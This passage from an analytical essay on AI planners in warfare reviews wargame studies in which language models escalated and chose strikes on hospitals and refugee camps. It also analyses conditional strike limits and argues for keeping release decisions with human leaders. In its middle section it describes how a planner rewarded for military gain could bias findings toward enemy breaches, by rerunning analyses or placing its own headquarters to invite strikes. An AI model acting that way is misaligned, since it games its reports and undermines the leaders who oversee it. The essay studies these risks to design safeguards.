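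Lowering the model's temperature, which controls how random its answers are, from 1 to 0.01 cut the average escalation score by 48%. Asking the model to write privately about ways to de-escalate before it acted cut the score by 57% and eliminated nuclear attacks. Giving the model a short summary of research on escalation cut the score by only 8%.

Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security work are premature, but their experiment is too narrow to support this. It used one model and a scenario that began without a crisis, and it did not measure whether the countries achieved their aims. A low score also does not show good judgement, since a model could get one by ignoring every breach as well as by correctly recognising an accident. Telling a planner to de-escalate should reduce false alarms, but it may also lead the planner to excuse real attacks.

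### Limits on targets

Two studies tested whether models respect legal limits when they choose targets. Drinkall ran 90 simulations of an air war between six invented countries, 30 with each of GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1. In each of 14 turns, a country could choose up to three actions from a list of 30. Five of the 30 were strikes on civilian targets: a hospital, a refugee camp, a religious gathering, a commercial airport and a residential city.

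Llama chose such strikes an average of 3.5 times per simulation, GPT-4o 1.5 times and Gemini 0.9 times. The results varied so much between simulations that only the difference between Llama and Gemini was statistically reliable. Drinkall estimated how many civilians each strike would kill, based on a few real attacks of the same kind. The average for strikes on civilian and dual-use targets, such as railway stations and power plants, rose from 16.5 deaths in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones.

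Retaliation might explain the rise, with the models treating earlier attacks on civilians as permission to respond in kind. The models may also have chosen worse targets as the war continued, regardless of what their enemies did. The published measures cannot separate these explanations, because they count a strike on a hospital the same way whether or not the attacker had just lost a hospital of its own. Drinkall kept the models' written reasons for later study, and searching them for references to earlier attacks would be a useful first step.

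*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945, with the names removed. Legal experts marked the rules that applied to each scenario. The best commercial models mostly recommended lawful actions, but small models meant for portable equipment recommended unlawful ones in nearly 70% of cases. Models that wrote out their reasoning committed fewer inadvertent violations.

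Some of the scenarios involved human shields. An enemy that uses civilians as shields breaks the law, but the attacker must still protect those civilians. Such scenarios can test whether a model wrongly treats an enemy's breach as lifting an unconditional limit. A fair test would need a second version of each scenario with the same target and civilians but no enemy breach. If the model approved the attack more readily in the version with the breach, the breach itself would have affected its judgement.

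Li and colleagues also removed between 20% and 80% of the tactical information from scenarios in some runs, and inserted contradictory reports from credible sources in others. They did this to measure how well models planned with incomplete or conflicting intelligence. Their scenarios could be adapted to study apparent breaches, for example by having two sources disagree about whether the enemy had put soldiers in a hospital.

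### The missing experiment

None of these studies required a model to decide whether to keep a limit after a disputed breach. Payne hid the cause of accidents but included no agreed limit. The repeated games made restraint conditional but reported every move correctly. The targeting tests included legal limits, but those limits did not depend on the enemy's conduct.

A simple experiment could involve two countries at war that have agreed not to bomb each other's cities. Either may end the agreement if the other deliberately breaks it. The model plans operations for one country, then receives reports that bombs have fallen on a residential district. It can keep to the agreement, protest, wait for an inquiry, retaliate once on a limited scale or end the agreement.

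The experimenter would set the cause in advance and vary it between runs while keeping the damage the same. The cause might be a deliberate attack, a lost crew, a disobedient commander, another country's aircraft or a false report. Some runs should contain a deliberate attack disguised as an accident. Otherwise a model could get a perfect score by never answering that the enemy had broken the limit.

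The instructions could also include figures that make some answers better than others. Suppose deliberate breaches are as rare and detectors as accurate as in the earlier example, and wrongly ending the limit does three times as much harm as wrongly keeping it. The model should then end the limit only if the chance that the apparent breach was deliberate is above 75%.

| Reports the model receives | Chance of a deliberate breach | Better choice |
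|---|---|---|
| One alarm | 28% | Keep the limit |
| Two alarms, the second copied from the first | 28% | Keep the limit |
| Two alarms from detectors that share half of their false alarms | 42% | Keep the limit |
| Two independent alarms | 88% | End the limit |

A model that only counted alarms would treat the last three rows alike. If a model distinguished them correctly when given figures, the experimenter could replace the figures with ordinary intelligence reports and see whether it still did. The option to wait would also need a stated disadvantage, since waiting would otherwise always be the safest answer.

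Other versions could change one thing at a time. The enemy might stay silent, deny the attack, or apologise and punish the crew. The model might have an hour to decide or a week. Its instructions might reward winning the war or keeping the limit. In another version, the model's own side would bomb a city by accident, and the experimenter would see whether the model advised its government to admit the mistake. Payne's players never admitted their accidents, but they were competing for territory and had no agreement to save.

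The experiment would also need human participants for comparison, because officers and officials might misjudge disputed breaches just as often as a model does, or make different mistakes. Jensen and colleagues report that in an earlier wargame about a conflict between the United States and China, models could be more aggressive than national security experts.

Measuring false-alarm rates would take many more incidents than the 46 accidents in Payne's tournament. Suppose one model raised a false alarm after 5% of innocent incidents and another after 10%. An experimenter would need about 435 innocent incidents per model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. Testing for rarer errors takes far more incidents. To be 95% confident that a planner raises fewer than one false alarm per thousand innocent incidents, testers would have to give it about 3,000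 different ones and find no false alarms.

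## Writing conditional limits for an AI planner

Armed forces already use AI in planning, though official accounts say people make the decisions. All US combatant commands use the Maven Smart System, a command-and-control platform for analysing intelligence and operational data, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (2026). CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that it helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, wrote that May in his *Written Statement for the Record* (2026) that the total had passed 13,000 within weeks.

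Tools that propose plans are newer. The Department of War's *War Department Launches AI Acceleration Strategy to Secure American Military AI Dominance* lists a project to develop AI agents for work "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The Army Research Laboratory's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026) describes an experimental program that generates and compares courses of action for human planners. NATO bought its own version of Maven in March 2025, and NCIA's *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025) lists planning and targeting among the system's purposes.

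The American agents scan intelligence and give commanders options within seconds. The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* states that the network "does not autonomously select or strike targets". According to a briefing from POST, the British Parliament's research office, Britain has a policy of "meaningful human control", and people will make the decisions in its planned digital targeting web. The main American directive on autonomy, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), requires human judgment over the use of force, but it covers weapon systems and excludes other software, so it seems not to apply to a program that only plans.

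None of these official accounts describes software that decides whether an enemy's actions have released a country from a promise. An AI planner that did so remains hypothetical. Drinkall distinguishes three levels of delegation: a model may advise, propose actions that it cannot carry out, or act on its own authority. The official accounts describe only the first two, but a badly written limit can do harm at any of the three.

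### A simple rule and its gaps

The simplest conditional limit for a planner would forbid strikes on class X unless the enemy has deliberately struck class X. Suppose two countries at war have promised to spare each other's power stations. The stations supply both armies and count as lawful targets, so only the promise protects them. Each government gives its planner this rule, with power stations as class X.

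The rule does not define a breach. A drone might hit a substation two kilometres from the plant, or a cyberattack might shut the plant down without damaging it. Wreckage from a drone that the defenders shot down might land on a turbine hall. If one side's list of protected sites includes substations and the other's does not, both planners can follow their instructions exactly and still give each other grounds for release.

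False alarms are possible because the rule refers to what the enemy has done, but a planner can act only on its evidence. In practice the rule becomes "unless the planner finds that the enemy has deliberately struck a power station", which does not specify how probable a deliberate strike must be. Given the same written instructions, one planner might lift the limit at 51% probability and another at 99%.

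Attribution can also fail, and the rule leaves open whether an enemy commander who ignored orders counts as "the enemy".

The rule doesn't require a proportionate response either. If the enemy deliberately damages one transformer, the planner may destroy all forty of the enemy's power stations. Like the strategy that never forgives, the rule also never restores the limit, because "has struck" stays true forever. An attack in the first week of the war would still release the planner from the limit in the third year, even if the enemy had apologised and struck nothing since.

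A better rule might read:

- Do not strike any power station on the list that both governments hold.
- Only the cabinet may suspend this limit, after an inquiry finds it at least 90% likely that the enemy's government ordered a strike on a listed station.
- The cabinet must first warn the enemy publicly and allow three days for an answer.
- A suspension permits strikes on no more stations than the enemy struck.
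- The limit binds again after seven days unless the cabinet makes a new finding.

This version still has flaws. Stations differ greatly in size, so equal numbers do not mean equal harm. An enemy could also strike once, stop during the three days and strike again a month later. The cabinet would then have to decide whether it faced one series of breaches or two separate incidents.

### A planner that gains from release

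A limit may make a planner's objective harder to reach. If the planner is rewarded for defeating the enemy's army quickly, and destroying power stations would help, then each finding that the enemy has committed a breach allows a plan that is better for that objective.

The earlier formula for ending a limit can include this gain. F is the harm from ending the limit wrongly, M is the harm from keeping it wrongly, and p is the probability of a deliberate breach. Let G be the value that the planner's objective gives to striking the stations. Ending the limit then scores better if

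(1 − p) × F − G < p × M,

which rearranges to

p > (F − G) / (F + M).

With F at 9 and M at 1, the threshold is 90% if there is no military gain (G = 0). If G is 4, it falls to 50%. If G is 7, it falls to 20%, so the single alarm in the earlier example would be enough to end the limit, even though it implied only a 28% chance of a deliberate breach. If G is more than 9, ending the limit scores better whatever the evidence. The government had already allowed for the military gain when it decided that the limit was worth keeping. The planner's objective either counts that gain a second time or counts it and leaves out F.

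A planner could bias its findings toward breaches without making any false reports, by stopping an investigation as soon as one analysis indicates a breach and ordering another analysis whenever the result is innocent. Suppose each analysis wrongly indicates a breach in 0.5% of innocent incidents, and the planner runs up to five independent analyses of each incident. The false-alarm rate per incident rises to about 2.5%. With 50 innocent incidents a day, the chance of at least one false alarm on the first day rises from 22% to 71%.

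A planner could even make breaches more likely. If it placed a mobile headquarters beside one of its own side's power stations, an enemy attack on the headquarters might damage the station. Each step would look like ordinary military planning.

People can have the same conflict of interest, as General Jodl did when he planned terror attacks on Britain in 1940. But a government can design an AI planner to avoid some of that conflict. It can give the planner no credit for damage to power stations, even after release, which sets G to zero. It can also have a separate system assess incidents, reward that system only for accuracy, and fix the number of analyses before an incident occurs.

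These points follow from an argument about incentives and some arithmetic. Payne reports that in the simulated nuclear crises, one model interpreted an opponent's mismatched signals as "either deliberate deception or poor impulse control—we should assume the former". But all the games rewarded escalation, so we cannot tell from them how much the reward contributed to this suspicious interpretation.

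### How soon a false release becomes likely

Suppose a planner examines 50 innocent incidents a day and wrongly finds a deliberate breach in 0.5% of them. This false-alarm rate is a tenth of the rate in the earlier detector example. If the errors are independent, the chance of getting through ten days without one is

0.995^500 ≈ 8%.

The chance of at least one false release in ten days is therefore about 92%. It is 22% by the end of the first day and passes 50% on the third. The planner would raise an average of 2.5 false alarms over the ten days, but under the simple rule the first one ends the limit permanently.

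For a large air campaign, 50 incidents a day is a modest number. If one in twenty of the 1,000 targets on the first day of the Iran war had stood near a protected site, an enemy planner would have had to judge 50 incidents from that day alone.

Requiring a second alarm would lower the risk:

| Evidence needed for release | False-alarm rate | Chance of a false release within ten days |
|---|---|---|
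| One alarm | 0.5% | 92% |
| Two alarms, from detectors that share half of their false alarms | 0.25% | 71% |
| Two alarms, from fully independent detectors | 0.0025% | 1.2% |

Greater caution also means missing more breaches. If each independent detector notices 95% of real breaches, both notice only about 90%.

Errors that come in groups change the result. If a faulty sensor produced the same average number of false alarms but in batches of five, the chance of at least one batch in ten days would be about 39%. But a batch might be more dangerous than a single alarm, because five apparent strikes in one night look like a deliberate campaign.

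To keep the risk to 1% over ten days, the planner could mistake no more than about one in 50,000 innocent incidents for a breach. To be 95% confident that a planner met this standard, testers would need to run it on about 150,000 different innocent incidents without a false alarm. They might simulate that many, but the result would then depend on how closely the simulated incidents resembled real ones.

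### Two planners facing each other

If both sides use such a planner and each examines 50 incidents a day, the chance that at least one of them makes a false release is 39% on the first day and over 99% within ten days. The next table shows what could follow if both planners use the simple rule and have the authority to order strikes.

| Event | Finding by A's planner | Finding by B's planner |
|---|---|---|
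| One of A's air-defence missiles misses a drone and hits a power station in A | B deliberately struck the station, so the limit has ended | No finding, because B attacked nothing |
| A strikes three power stations in B | A is answering a breach | A deliberately struck first, so the limit has ended |
| B strikes three power stations in A | B has committed further breaches | B is answering a breach |
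| Both sides strike more power stations | The limit remains ended | The limit remains ended |

Only the first finding was mistaken. A and B each struck three stations on purpose, so a more accurate detector could not end the exchange, though it could have prevented it.

Correcting the mistake would not restore the limit either. Suppose engineers in A examine the fragments and find that the first missile was A's own. A's planner deletes its original finding and applies the rule again. But the false alarm has by now led B to strike three power stations deliberately, so the condition for release is met.

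A could fix this by adding an exception for enemy strikes that answer a mistaken strike by its own side. This is the principle behind contrite tit-for-tat, and it works only after A has discovered its error. B's planner would also need a reason to stop. A's government could suspend its strikes, publish the fragments and offer compensation, but the simple rule gives B's planner no way to take these steps into account.

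Fast retaliation makes the error harder to correct. German investigators took six days to identify the Freiburg bomb. If each planner replied within twelve hours of the other's strikes, the two sides would have exchanged about a dozen attacks in that time. A public warning with a waiting period would give B a chance to learn of the accusation before any strike, deny it and send its flight records to a neutral state. In this case, the legal duty to warn an enemy before a reprisal would also help catch mistakes.

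This sequence is deduced from the rule, not observed in an experiment. Real governments could intervene at any point, and either planner might have orders to consult them. But if officials intervened only after the first exchange, they would face an enemy that really had struck their power stations.

### Four ways to divide the decision

A government can give an AI planner unconditional limits, let it judge breaches itself, have it collect evidence for national leaders, or allow it to tighten limits but never loosen them.

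| Design | Result of a false alarm | Fit with the law of reprisal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional limits | The limit holds | The planner takes no reprisals | The enemy may exploit the limit |
| Planner judges breaches | The limit ends at once | Fails the requirement of a decision at the highest level | One error can start an exchange |
| Leaders judge breaches | Leaders can reject the alarm | Can meet every condition if the law permits reprisals against the target | Leaders may simply approve |
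| Planner may only tighten | The limit holds or becomes stricter | The planner can stop a reprisal but not start one | Unneeded restrictions accumulate |

Unconditional limits suit anything the law protects regardless of the enemy's conduct, such as prisoners and, for most parties to Protocol I, civilians. An "unless" clause in such a limit would be a mistake even if the planner could always tell whether the condition had been met.

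That leaves two main uses for a conditional limit. One is a promise to spare lawful targets, like the power stations in the example. A government may end such a promise without meeting the conditions for a reprisal. The other is a limit on the few otherwise unlawful acts that a state may still commit in reprisal, which must meet all of those conditions.

A planner that judges breaches itself cannot meet those conditions. The duties to inquire, to warn the enemy and to respond in proportion all concern a particular breach, so leaders cannot fulfil them in advance by approving the rule. Even where the law leaves a government free to end a promise, this design carries the 92% risk.

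In the design where leaders judge breaches, the planner can gather radar tracks, reports and photographs but cannot change its own instructions. It should list possible accidental explanations alongside the case for a breach, and identify sources that share an origin. Elbaum and Panter warn that language models may not detect when important context is missing. A file that omitted key evidence, as the second Freiburg inquiry's did, could mislead leaders even if everything in it were true.

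A planner that may only tighten limits could add a school to the protected list or pause strikes after learning of a ceasefire, but only people could remove the school or resume the strikes. This restriction is useful because if the planner protects a lawful target by mistake, an officer can put it back on the target list the next morning, whereas nobody can undo a mistaken strike.

The disadvantage is that restrictions accumulate. If the planner wrongly removed 1% of the remaining lawful targets each day, 26% would be gone after 30 days. Officers would have to review the list regularly and might start restoring targets in bulk without examining each one. An enemy could also broadcast false ceasefire notices or put civilian markings on its depots. These restrictions should therefore expire after a short time unless a person renews them.

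A government could combine the designs by making the legal protections unconditional, leaving its leaders to decide on the remaining limits, and letting the planner tighten any of them. A single machine error could then no longer end a limit, but the case for this combination rests on argument and invented figures. A test would compare the designs on the same set of disputed breaches.

### Objections and replies

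An enemy that knows it will face no reply in kind may strike first. Some evidence from games supports this. Payne describes an earlier study with Baptiste Alloui-Cros of nearly 32,000 decisions by language models in repeated prisoner's dilemma tournaments. OpenAI's models remained highly cooperative, which proved catastrophic in hostile environments, while Google's Gemini exploited cooperative opponents. A planner with an unconditional limit would be exposed in the same way if its side had no other means of responding.

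In war, retaliation in kind is rarely the only possible response. A country that has promised to spare the enemy's power stations can still attack the airfields and launchers used to strike its own. It can also strengthen its air defences, or ask its allies for more weapons and sanctions. Whether these responses hurt the enemy as much as its attacks help it depends on the war. If the enemy is winning the war by attacking power stations, and only retaliation in kind would stop it, a limit that nobody can suspend may do more harm than good. This is a reason to let leaders suspend the limit, but not to let the planner do so.

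Some strategists would go further and automate the response, because an enemy may doubt that leaders will carry out their threats. Payne cites survey experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) suggesting that people may find nuclear threats more credible when an automated system backs them, because it reduces human control. These experiments tested how people perceive threats, not whether a government at war holds back.

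Deterrence also depends on the enemy being safer if it keeps the limit. With the error rates above, an enemy that never struck a power station would have a 92% chance of losing its protection within ten days. Striking one would raise the chance to over 99%, so the enemy would gain little from restraint. With two independent detectors, the chance would be 1.2% for an enemy that kept the limit and about 90% for one that broke it. An automatic threat therefore deters only if false alarms are very rare.

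A state can also threaten reprisals without giving its planner any power to order them. The government can announce that it may respond, keep aircraft ready, and have a separate staff prepare the targets on a network that the planner cannot reach. The enemy sees the same aircraft and hears the same warning whether or not the planner can order a reprisal. Britain already divides authority in this way among people. Its reservation to Protocol I keeps open the option of certain reprisals, but its rules forbid commanders to order them without Cabinet approval. The British example does not show that such threats work, because an enemy may still think that ministers will hesitate.

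Delay is a more practical difficulty. A cabinet may need days to examine an attack that a planner could answer in minutes, and the enemy may strike again in the meantime. But only strikes on the protected class need to wait, and a reprisal seldom loses its purpose within a few days. Meanwhile, air defences can keep firing, and pilots can attack the units responsible.

The exception is an attack that could destroy a country's ability to respond. The country's leaders would then need to decide faster, for example by naming deputies and rehearsing the procedure. Elbaum and Panter observe that crises often require leaders to slow events down so tempers can cool. The strength of the reply to the objection about delay depends on how much harm the enemy can do while the cabinet deliberates.

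Leaders may also approve the planner's finding without examining it. Drinkall argues that tools that propose courses of action change a commander's range of choices, unlike tools that only display information. If ministers see one conclusion stated with confidence and three plans for retaliation, they may never discuss whether there was a breach. Drinkall also discusses the concern that when people and machines share decisions, nobody may be clearly responsible.

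With 50 innocent incidents a day and a 0.5% false-alarm rate, the value of human review depends on how many false alarms the leaders reject:

| Share of false alarms that leaders reject | Chance of a false release within ten days |
|---|---|
| None | 92% |
| Half | 71% |
| 90% | 22% |
| 99% | 2.5% |

Even leaders who catch nine false alarms out of ten would face more than a one in five chance of ending the limit by mistake. They therefore need better evidence as well as the formal authority to refuse, and that evidence should not all come from one model. According to Stanley's testimony, AI agents already give American personnel real-time guidance on the law of armed conflict. If the same model reported a breach, drafted the response and advised ministers that the response was lawful, one misreading could affect all three documents, and ministers might mistake the agreement among them for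 confirmation.

Several safeguards could make the review more than a formality. Officials could give ministers the evidence before the planner's conclusion, and at least one source could come from people who had not seen the planner's file. A government can also test its procedure by adding invented incidents to exercises, some innocent and some deliberate, and recording which ones officials judge correctly. If they rejected all of 29 varied false alarms, the government could be 95% confident that they would reject at least 90% of similar ones.
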